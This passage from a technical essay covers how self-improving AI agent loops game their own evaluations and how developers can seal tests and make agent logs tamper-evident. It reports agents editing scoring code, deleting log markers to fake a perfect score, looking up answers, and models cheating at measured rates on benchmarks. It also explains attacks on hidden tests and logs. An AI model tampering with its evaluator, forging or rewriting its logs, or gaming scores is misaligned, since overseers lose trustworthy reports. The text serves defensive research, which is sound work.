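The last column matters because every later version in an improvement loop can inherit a bad edit, whereas tampering in a single benchmark run spoils only one result. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten rounds were still active in the final agents after 80 to 100 rounds.

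Suppose an early edit adds 6 points to the score of every version that inherits it, without improving the work. The loop can still rank those versions correctly against one another. But a version without the edit must be 6 points better to get the same score, so the loop may abandon a better line of agents.

The counts don't show that selection favours tampering, though. At the average rates, five or six HyperAgents rounds would produce 5.2 findings, and three rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine would produce 3.5. Copying alone could explain these totals. Testing whether tampered versions survive more often would require comparing the winning lineages with the abandoned ones.

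The systems also differed in the kind of tampering Luna reported. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. ADAS had the most in execution (42%), and the Darwin Gödel Machine had an unusually large share in recording (30%). Nearly half of AFlow's findings concerned provenance, but it had only 21 findings. A check that covers only the scoring program would miss much of this tampering.

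### How far to trust these rates

The audit's rates are one model's opinion, and Luna's known error rates can't be used to correct them. For ADAS, the Rogan–Gladen correction for an imperfect judge gives

$$\frac{84.6 - 6.3}{74.9 - 6.3} \approx 1.14$$

or 114% of iterations, which is impossible. The correction fails because Luna's error rates apply to single edits, while an iteration can contain many.

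If an iteration has ten harmless edits and Luna has a 6.3% chance of flagging each one, it will raise at least one false alarm in 48% of such iterations. That figure is probably too high, because the harmless planted edits were designed to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits don't. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so the true rates of tampering could be higher or lower than the reported ones. The ranking of systems is doubtful too, because systems that make bigger changes give Luna more chances to flag something, correctly or not.

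The planted edits also came from a model in Luna's own family, and Luna may recognise those more easily than tampering by other models. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, but their main text gives no error rate for naturally occurring edits. The breakdown by type is even less certain, because Luna both found the planted tampering and named the right job of the harness in only 40.2% of cases, and the right obligation in 46.0%.

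Even a correct finding doesn't establish intent or how much, if at all, the edit inflated the score. HyperAgents agents can't edit the official evaluator, but the evaluation label covers any code that turns output into a score, so many of the HyperAgents findings may concern the agents' own internal checks. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent on Polyglot kept about two thirds of its apparent gain on the full benchmark, so tampering probably didn't produce most of that gain, unless the same edits also distorted the full test. Undoing each flagged edit and scoring the agent again would measure the edit's effect more directly.

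### A perfect score from missing logs

In one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiments, tampering clearly affected the score. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports in an appendix that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool's supposed output without running the tool. In one log, it invented a whole set of passing tests. The developers asked the system to fix this, scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, and ran the loop for 150 rounds.

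One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after removing the log markers the detector relied on. A loop that selected agents by score alone would rank it above the agent that had made real progress.

The developers had hidden the detection code from the agents while the agents edited themselves. They found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the code didn't stop the gaming entirely, because an agent could still change the logs that the code read.

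### How much can shortcuts distort a score?

An agent can also raise its score without touching the scoring code, by finding the answer instead of working it out. There is better evidence of how much this changes scores than there is for harness tampering. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The models, which were not improving themselves, had web access, and many solutions were online.

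When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of their attempts on average. Kouremetis and colleagues then checked every attempt for cheating, using a model judge, a pattern-matching program and human review. They found cheating in 78 of the 210 passes, so the models passed without cheating in 26.1% of attempts. Of the 22 models, 21 tried to cheat at least once.

It is tempting to call 26.1% the models' real ability, but that is too low. A model that looks up an answer might have solved the puzzle anyway. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately, and again with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure:

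| Instruction | Attempts with cheating | All passes | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Cheating means failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Clean passes rose by 8 to 10 points once the models had a reason not to cheat. Comparing these higher figures with the original 41.5% suggests that cheating added about 6 or 7 points to the average, rather than the 15 that the first row implies. The estimate is rough because the instructions may have changed how the models worked in other ways.

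Claude Opus 4.8 shows the problem most clearly. Without an instruction, it and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 puzzles, but only 8 of Opus 4.8's passes were clean, compared with 15 of GPT-5.5's. The two models would have tied under an acceptance gate that counted all passes, while GPT-5.5 would have been well ahead under one that counted only clean passes. With a plain instruction to work legitimately, Opus 4.8 passed 20 puzzles, all of them clean, and GPT-5.5 had 17 clean passes, a difference small enough to be chance.

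There are some reasons to discount the figures. Each model attempted each puzzle only once under each instruction, and differences of up to four puzzles could be noise. In the first condition, the instructions did not forbid searching for solutions, and nearly all of the cheating there involved web searches. It is debatable whether those searches count as cheating, but the score would still mislead anyone who took it as a measure of skill.

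The warnings also worked better against some shortcuts than others. Between the first and last conditions, attempts that involved web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but attempts that involved searching for answers inside the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched there only after receiving the strictest warning.

### Differences between current models

More recent models differ widely in how often they take shortcuts. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *CheatBench* at the Center for AI Safety to measure this, partly in response to incidents such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. The benchmark covers ten kinds of work. In nine of them, the model gets a task it should do honestly and an opportunity to cheat, and a fixed definition determines which actions count as cheating. Merely noticing a planted clue doesn't count, but an unsuccessful attempt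 to cheat often does. The tenth category measures how far a model shifts its forecasts toward the user's opinion or interests.

These are the results, in percent, for the overall score and three of the categories:

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 45 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 100 | 10 |
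| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 55 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 75 | 94 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 52 | 100 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 98 | 40 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 55 | 15 |

A model's overall cheating score doesn't reliably predict how often it will cheat on a particular kind of task. GPT-6 Sol scored 72% overall but never cheated in software engineering, the category closest to the work in most improvement loops. That category had only 20 tasks, so the result doesn't rule out occasional cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 had by far the lowest overall score, yet it cheated in most of the mathematical research tasks.

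The harness can affect an agent's cheating rate as much as the model does. Phan and colleagues first ran each model in its maker's own software, then ran six of them in a general-purpose harness. Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell slightly, from 51.7% to 49.2% (both averages leave out the forecasting category). When a system rewrites its own harness, the edit could change how often the agent cheats even though the model stays the same, so test results for the original agent may not apply to later versions.

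Reminders reduced cheating here too, though unevenly. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the task cut GPT-6 Astra's overall score from 47.4% to 2.8% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 13.1%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. Agents that said they suspected someone was testing their honesty cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for those that did not.

Several of the tasks are impossible to pass honestly, such as a counting puzzle whose checker rejects the correct count, so the rates don't show how often these models cheat in ordinary work. These tasks measure what an agent does when honest work keeps failing, which self-improving systems may well face. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

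### A loop in which reward hacking fell

Self-improvement need not make reward hacking more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent that improves other code. Reward hacking became less frequent as the agent evolved, as measured on a kind of task that the loop had never used.

AIDE² uses separate scores to guide the agent and to decide whether to accept a rewrite of it. While working on a task, the agent sees a public score and uses it to improve its solution. When the budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the harness grades on private data. An outer loop averages the private grades across tasks and accepts a rewrite of the agent only if the average beats the current best. The agent can't directly optimise the private grade, and every version has the same budget for each task.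 In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

Srikanth and colleagues then had the agents speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers later put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speedup in the training program or crashed there.

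| Agent | Reward hacking rate on 38 cases |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Version accepted at step 47 | 39% |
| Final version, accepted at step 85 | 32% |
| Agent developed by human engineers | 39% |

These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is fairly large, but the final version beats the human-engineered agent by only three cases. All the evolved versions come from one run, so another run might not show the same trend.

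The definition of reward hacking is also broad. A kernel that crashes in a real program may be a failed attempt at honest optimisation, so some of the decline could come from the agent learning to write sturdier code. That would still be an improvement, and it would narrow the gap between the score the agent sees and the result people want.

Srikanth and colleagues say they can't identify which rewrites caused the decline, but several new safeguards in the final agent might explain it. One adds a reminder to every coding prompt that private data will decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise. This seems a plausible cause, given how strongly reminders affected most of the models in the other experiments. Another safeguard penalises solutions with unusually high scores, but when the researchers replayed the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the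 agent chose. The experiment also doesn't show that separating the public and private scores caused the decline, because it had no comparison run without the separation.

The final agent also changed how one of its tasks was scored. A flaw in that task's private scoring script made every test case crash whenever one failed, and the agent added a small patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch also shows that code inside the agent could affect the private grading. If the patch raised the agent's grade, part of the measured improvement came from a change in the scoring, and a fair comparison would require rescoring the earlier versions with the same repair.

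## How can scoring be kept out of the system's reach?

The patch in AIDE² showed that hiding a test doesn't protect the program that scores it. A sealed test, whose contents and detailed results the system can neither read nor change, needs three barriers.

The system must not be able to change the evaluator. Otherwise it could edit the scoring program, drop failed tasks from the average or overwrite a saved result. Even without that access, it may still find the answers to the tasks and copy them, and the scoring program will mark them as correct.

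The system must also be unable to read the test, so that it can't copy the answers or hard-code the expected outputs. Hiding the test doesn't by itself stop the system from overwriting its score with a perfect one or from learning about the test through the scores it gets back.

The system must be unable to reconstruct the test from feedback. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the harness reports exact scores. The system can change one answer at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and learn every answer in about 100 submissions. Any useful feedback reveals something about the test, so this protection can only be partial.

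None of the three barriers fixes a bad test. *BenchShield* (2026), which describes software for monitoring agent benchmarks, treats every component that contributes to the score as something to protect. It also notes that a run can stay within every declared boundary and still exploit a weak criterion for success.

### A working layout

The agent works in its own workspace, where it may read the development tasks and score its work on them any number of times. When it submits a version, the harness makes a copy that the agent can't edit and computes a hash of that copy, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change. The hash keeps anyone from later mistaking another version for the one that got the score.

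A separate machine that the agent can't log in to holds the test and a clean copy of the scoring program. The machine runs the submitted version on the test. That version has to see the questions, so the machine gives it no network connection and wipes its files afterwards. A different process holds the correct answers and compares them with the outputs once the submitted version has stopped.

This separation is harder for code. Unit tests often load the submitted code into the same process as the test program, where the code can interfere with the results. Running the submission as a separate program and checking only its output is safer.

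The scoring machine then returns only a limited answer, such as SEAL's "accept" or "reject", while the logs and error messages stay on that machine. Response time can also reveal information, so the harness should send every answer after the same delay. The same layout can protect the anchor set for a model judge.

### What happens when one barrier is missing?

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested the first two barriers separately. Their agents had to improve small machine-learning models that predicted credit risk, classified images or judged the sentiment of sentences. Each agent got a fresh folder with the training script, the scoring script and the data, and could propose edits to any file. The harness logged which files the training script opened and checked whether the scoring script had changed.

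A scripted attacker tried to tamper with the score and to use the test data in training. It made 120 attempts under each arrangement with each of two language models, and the results were the same for both:

| Protection | Score tampering succeeded | Use of test data succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

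The harness locked the scorer by computing the score with a clean copy of the code from outside the folder. The attacker could still edit the scoring script in its folder, but the edit no longer affected the score. The results show that neither protection can replace the other. They don't show how hard the protections are to break, because the attack script only tried the two openings that the protections were designed to close. Atinafu and Cohen exclude attacks on the operating system, and their log can miss files that other programs read for the training script.

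They also ran ordinary agents that were told only to improve the metric. These agents tried to alter the scoring in half of the episodes and never opened the test data during training. Locking the scorer reduced successful tampering from 50% to zero but increased the median running time by roughly 25 to 31%.

I would not read much into the 50% figure. Atinafu and Cohen pooled equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, so a rate of exactly 50% could mean that one design always edited the scorer and the other never did. The models, TinyLlama and an early Qwen, are also much weaker than current ones.

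### Why a hidden test wears out

Even if the layout works perfectly and the agent learns only "yes" or "no" after each submission, the test becomes less reliable with use, because each answer reveals a little about the test's tasks. But there is a simple limit on how misleading the score can become.

Take a version that the developers chose without using the hidden test. Let $S$ be its score on $n$ hidden tasks and $P$ its true performance, both as fractions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

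$$\Pr(|S-P| > \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Now let the loop receive $T$ yes-or-no answers. There are $2^T$ possible sequences of answers, and each leads to one final version. In principle, someone could list all $2^T$ of these versions before drawing the hidden tasks. The actual final version must be on that list, so the chance that its score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the chances for every version on the list:

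$$\Pr(|S-P| > \varepsilon) \leq 2^T \times 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the acceptable chance of failure, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{T\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove the general form of this counting argument. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound gives these values:

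| Yes-or-no answers | Hidden tasks | Largest error, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single use) | 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 6.0 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 9.4 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 19.1 points |
| 20 | about 9,750 | 3.0 points |

The bound holds however capable the system is, but only under several assumptions. The hidden tasks must be independent random draws from the kind of work that matters. Twenty bug reports from the same project are unlikely to be independent, so a test made of such groups is effectively smaller than its number of tasks suggests. Each task's score must lie between 0 and 1, and the developers must fix the number of answers in advance. Information about the particular hidden tasks must reach the system only through those answers, not through its training data or any other route.

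The bound describes the worst case. In Hu and Tang's loops with 256 selection items, the selection score ended 1 to 5 points above accuracy on other items after 20 rounds. That gap is smaller than the 18.5-point error the bound would allow for only 20 yes-or-no answers, even though the loops used full scores, which reveal more.

A deliberate attack can get closer to the limit. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes one in which a participant submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote on each question. In a slightly stronger version, the participant also reverses the sheets that score worse than chance and includes them in the vote. If the participant submits 20 sheets for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and learns only whether each one beat chance, I calculate that the combined sheet would score about 54.5% on average.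 Its true performance would be 50%, because the participant knows nothing about the subject.

Scoring reveals less when a loop rarely accepts a change. If a loop submits 100 versions and must stop after five acceptances, there are only about 79 million possible sequences of answers, compared with roughly $10^{30}$ without that limit. With 1,000 tasks, the limit reduces the largest error from 19.1 points to 10.5. Dwork and colleagues use the same idea in their SparseValidate method. In practice, AIDE² accepted only seven of its 99 proposed rewrites.

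### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their paper uses error rates, but the algorithm is easier to follow with scores:

1. Choose a step size, such as 2 points.
2. Score each new version on the hidden test.
3. If it beats the best published score by more than the step size, publish its score, rounded to the nearest step.
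4. Otherwise, publish the previous best score again.

If four versions score 60.3, 61.5, 62.7 and 58.0, the Ladder publishes 60, 60, 62 and 62. The agent can't tell whether the second version was slightly better than the first or much worse, so it can't build on small, lucky gains. With a step size of 2 points, the published score can rise only about 50 times, however many versions the agent submits. This limit keeps the number of possible answer sequences small, as in the counting argument.

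The Ladder guarantees that the published score stays close to the true performance of the best version so far. For $k$ submissions and a suitable step size, the error is, with high probability, at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

If the harness publishes nearly exact scores for $k$ submissions on $n$ tasks, an attacker can create an error on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with $k$ than the Ladder's error bound does. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. The Ladder doesn't give an accurate score for every version, and its guarantee is weak for small tests. For 20 submissions and 1,000 tasks, their theorem allows an error of more than 30 points.

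Choosing the step size in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a variant that sets it automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two versions of the system. They call this test a heuristic, since it doesn't correct for repeated use.

In simulations with 4,000 hidden labels, the automatic version had only a small bias under their attack, while near-exact scores became badly misleading. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder did little harm to the ranking, but not that it prevented overfitting.

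A participant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder by collecting separate feedback through each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden tasks the Ladder's guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A self-improving system with many parallel branches can collect separate feedback in a similar way, so its branches should share a single Ladder.

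### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout, lets a system check whether its gains on visible development tasks carry over to hidden ones. A holdout is a set of examples kept aside for testing. The algorithm starts with a budget for the number of times it may reveal a discrepancy:

1. Score the new version on the development tasks and on the hidden tasks.
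2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, return the development score.
3. If they differ by more, return the hidden score with some random noise added, and subtract one from the budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold so that the system can't infer its exact value. If a version hasn't overfitted, the algorithm returns a number the system already had, which reveals only that the hidden score is close to it. Checking a version that has overfitted uses up some of the budget, but the algorithm returns a corrected estimate, which is more helpful than a plain rejection.

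While the budget lasts, every answer will be within a chosen tolerance $\tau$ of true performance with probability at least $1-\beta$. For $m$ questions and a budget of $B$, the number of hidden tasks needed is on the order of

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2} \times \min\left(B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right)$$

The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so a large hidden set is enough to answer an enormous number of them, as long as few reveal overfitting.

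Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with meaningless data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. They then selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared over 63% accurate. Thresholdout estimated its accuracy correctly to within about 4 points. When the researchers made 20 attributes informative, they still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

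The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect a published result. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) showed that a sample can in principle support accurate answers to exponentially many questions, even if each question depends on earlier answers. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) reduced the sample sizes needed for such guarantees. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ such questions from a sample of size $n$ in the worst case. The Ladder avoids this limit by tracking only the best version, and Thresholdout by restricting how often it reveals overfitting.

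For short loops, Thresholdout's formal guarantee is much less useful than the simple counting bound. With 20 questions, a budget of five and a tolerance of 10 points, the constants in the proof require more than 5 million hidden tasks. With yes-or-no answers, the counting bound limits the error to 9.4 points using 1,000 tasks. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

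### Choosing a protection

Developers can combine several simpler measures:

| Measure | What it helps with | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Keeps answers out of training data and web searches | Still wears out with use |
| Fresh problems every round | Earlier feedback reveals nothing about the new tasks | Needs many tasks, and their difficulty may vary |
| Rotation among hidden sets | Limits the feedback about each set | Scores on different sets are not directly comparable |
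| Query budget | Caps the total feedback | The loop gets fewer attempts |
| Final test never used for selection | Gives an unbiased score for the finished version | Can't improve the choice of version |

Using fresh problems each time gives the strongest protection but takes many more tasks than reusing one set. Keeping the error to at most 3 points takes about 2,050 tasks for a single use, so 20 fresh sets would take about 41,000. Reusing one set for 20 yes-or-no answers takes about 9,750 tasks for the same accuracy.

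Rotation helps only if new tasks keep arriving. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 tasks into four sets and uses each for five answers. The bound for each set is then 12 points, worse than the 9.4 points from using all 1,000 tasks for all 20 answers. When a new set replaces an old one, the harness has to score the current version on both sets, or a change in difficulty will look like a change in performance.

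If the main goal is an accurate final score, a separate final test takes the fewest resources. About 2,050 unused tasks give an error of at most 3 points, however badly the loop has overfitted its selection test. Kaggle similarly ranks participants on a private part of the test after a contest ends. But if a developer restarts the loop because they dislike the final result, the final test becomes a selection test.

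Rounding the scores gives little protection unless the rounding is coarse. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which barely hindered Blum and Hardt's attack. Rounding starts to help when the steps are about as large as the ordinary noise in a score, which is around 1.6 points for 4,000 tasks.

### What secrecy costs

Large hidden tests can be expensive to run. The Darwin Gödel Machine spent about $350 on 60 SWE-bench tasks. At that price, scoring one version on 9,750 tasks would cost about $57,000, and doing so 20 times would cost over $1 million. Many developers will have to accept a larger error or use cheaper tasks.

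Limited feedback also makes it harder to improve the system. An agent told only that its new version failed can't determine which tasks that version got wrong, or whether the cause was a bad idea or a missing file. Readable development tasks can provide some of that information, but they may not reveal a problem that occurs only in the hidden test.

Developers may then want to read the hidden logs. If they change the agent's instructions because of what they find, they pass information about the test to the system. The counting bound then no longer holds, even though the agent never opened a hidden file. A sensible rule is to move a hidden task to the development set once anyone has used it to diagnose a problem, and to replace it with a new hidden task.

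### When the hidden test is wrong

A sealed test can also be invalid, and two audits by OpenAI show how common this can be. One, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examines a 500-task version of SWE-bench that software engineers had already screened for faulty tasks. Models taking this benchmark don't see the tests used to grade their work. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

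The auditors found serious problems in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the code and so rejected other correct solutions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't ask for. The audit focused on tasks that models often failed, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark.

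The answers had also leaked into training data because SWE-bench uses public code, and hiding the tests during the evaluation could not undo that. OpenAI found that for some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. Some faulty tests require a specific function name, so a model that remembers the name can pass where a correct fix under another name would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included knowledge of a later software release that named the required parameter.

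OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks among the 731 in the public set (27.4%), while a parallel review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). Besides overly strict tests and unclear instructions, the reviewers found tests that passed incomplete work. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agent review in 4.1%.

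The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task would still need 8 to 14 percentage points from the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of those passes may reflect good work, since a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. But an acceptance gate that used these tests could reject correct changes and keep incomplete ones.

Hiding a test makes such faults harder to find, because fewer people can inspect it. Developers should therefore have people outside the loop check the tests before sealing them, ideally by trying several correct solutions and some deliberately incomplete ones. OpenAI now favours privately written benchmarks but says this approach takes a lot of resources.

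Fixing a bad test may not undo its effects on the system. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave HyperAgents coding tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which normal checks would reject. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Developers who repair a test also need to recheck the versions the faulty one helped select.

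## How can records of an agent's actions be protected against silent changes?

Old versions can be rechecked only if someone recorded which version ran, on which test and with which evaluator. The record must also be protected from tampering. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. They documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts of the agents' actions, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026).

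A tamper-evident log makes later edits and deletions detectable. It doesn't prevent them, and an intact log can still be incomplete or false.

### What a record needs to contain

The provenance of a score is its recorded origin. Someone who wants to trace a score back to the run that produced it needs roughly these fields:

| Field | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Hash of the agent's files, and of its parent's | Which version earned the score and which edits it inherited |
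| Hash of the scoring code, or the judge's model and instructions | Whether two scores come from the same standard |
| Hash of the test set | Whether two versions faced the same tasks |
| Run settings, such as the time limit, random seed and number of attempts | Whether a score reflects one attempt or the best of five |
| Tool calls with their arguments and outputs | Whether the agent solved the task or looked up the answer |
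| Raw result for every task | Whether the average leaves out failed tasks |

Few existing designs cover the whole list, because their designers had other uses in mind. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for investigating accidents, such as a coding agent deleting a company's database. Each entry has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent drew on, the code versions involved, and who delegated the task. None of the eight is specifically for an evaluator or a test set, so a log for an improvement loop would need added fields for both.

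Recording the proposed action separately from the executed one is useful in a self-improving loop because a difference between them may mean the harness has changed. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy check. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a lookup in the structured log returned just the correct one.

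### Committing to a test before the run

The hashes in the table come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the usual choice, always produces the same 32 bytes from the same file. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing.

A hash depends on a record's exact bytes, so `{"seed": 7, "score": 0.5}` and `{"score": 0.50, "seed": 7}` have different hashes even though they contain the same information. Software therefore has to convert every record to one standard form before hashing it, or an auditor may mistake a formatting difference for tampering.

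A developer can use a hash to commit to a test set without revealing it. Before the run, the developer sends the hash to an outside party, who records the time. Later, an auditor receives the test set and recomputes the hash. If the hashes match, the developer didn't replace or remove any tasks after seeing the scores. The commitment should also cover the scoring code and the rule for averaging, because dropping failed tasks from the average has much the same effect as removing them from the test.

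If the committed file contains only the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, the agent can learn them by hashing all 1,048,576 possible answer sheets and finding the one that matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. A developer could also commit to ten test sets and later reveal only the one that makes its system look best, so the outside party should keep every commitment and ask about the unused ones.

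As Brömme points out, the timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain time, so the developer still has to show that the run came afterwards. The outside party could reply to the commitment with a random number that sets the order of the tasks. A run in that order can't have started before the number arrived, though the developer could still have done practice runs earlier.

### Hash chains

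Hashing each log entry separately offers little protection, because anyone who edits an entry can replace its hash as well. A hash chain links the entries. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data, the hash of each entry is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Every entry also stores the hash of the one before it. Here is a log of four entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

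| Entry | Content | Stored previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version A scored 52 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Version B scored 47 | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3 | Loop accepted version B | 9c07 | e25b |
| 4 | Version C scored 55 | e25b | 71d8 |

Suppose someone changes the 47 in entry 2 to 57 to hide that the loop accepted a worse version. The hash of entry 2 becomes b4e6, but entry 3 still stores the old hash, 9c07. Anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch.

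But a person or program that can edit the whole log can make all the links match again. They put b4e6 into entry 3, which changes that entry's hash to 0a93, and then put 0a93 into entry 4, whose hash becomes c51f. This requires no secret and very little computing time.

The only remaining trace of the edit is that the log now ends in c51f instead of 71d8. Someone who wrote down 71d8 before the edit can prove that the log has changed. That saved value is a checkpoint, a short cryptographic summary of the log at one moment. Another party must hold it, because whoever rewrites the log can also replace a checkpoint stored in the same folder.

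Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by editing a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, one at a time. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits but missed the one to the final entry, because no later entry stored its hash. Saving the hashes of each batch of 100 events allowed that edit to be detected too. They then made a second version of the log with all its hashes correctly computed. Neither the chain nor the batch hashes detected the substitution in any of ten trials, while comparison with an outside checkpoint detected it every time.

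Entries written since the last checkpoint are unprotected. At one event per second, a checkpoint every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of history open to rewriting, and one every 1,000 events leaves up to about 17 minutes. In an improvement loop, natural times for a checkpoint include just before a test run and just after the harness computes the score.

### Signatures and keys that change

A checkpoint can show that a log has changed, but not who wrote the entries. A digital signature helps identify the writer, who uses a private key to compute a tag for each entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check the tag but can't use that key to create one.

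Some systems instead use a message authentication code, which is faster but uses the same secret key to make and check tags, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. Kodathala (2026) uses these codes in *aiAuthZ* to verify users' messages to an agent and acknowledges this drawback. The system's operator can trust the tags, but an outsider can't tell whether the operator forged them.

Both methods fail once an attacker has the key. If a self-improving system can read the signing key on its own machine, it can rewrite the log and sign everything again. In an invented example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), an agent's log is signed and chained and passes every check, but an auditor still can't rule out a rewrite because nobody outside the company holds a checkpoint.

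In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a way to protect entries written before a break-in. The logging machine starts with a secret key $A_1$, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. After using key $A_j$ to tag entry $j$, the logging machine computes the next key and deletes the old one:

$$A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

If an attacker takes over after entry 500, it finds key $A_{501}$. It can compute every later key, but it can't run the hash function backwards to get $A_{500}$, so it can't forge tags for the first 500 entries. The trusted machine can compute all the keys from $A_1$ and check every tag.

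The attacker can still write false entries from 501 onwards. It can also cut the log off at entry 450, and the shortened log will pass the check unless the trusted machine has a record of how many entries there should be. The protection also depends on no copies of the old keys surviving. If a system can edit its harness, an early edit might save each key before the harness deletes it, so the system must not be able to edit the code that handles the keys.

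### Proving one entry without showing the rest

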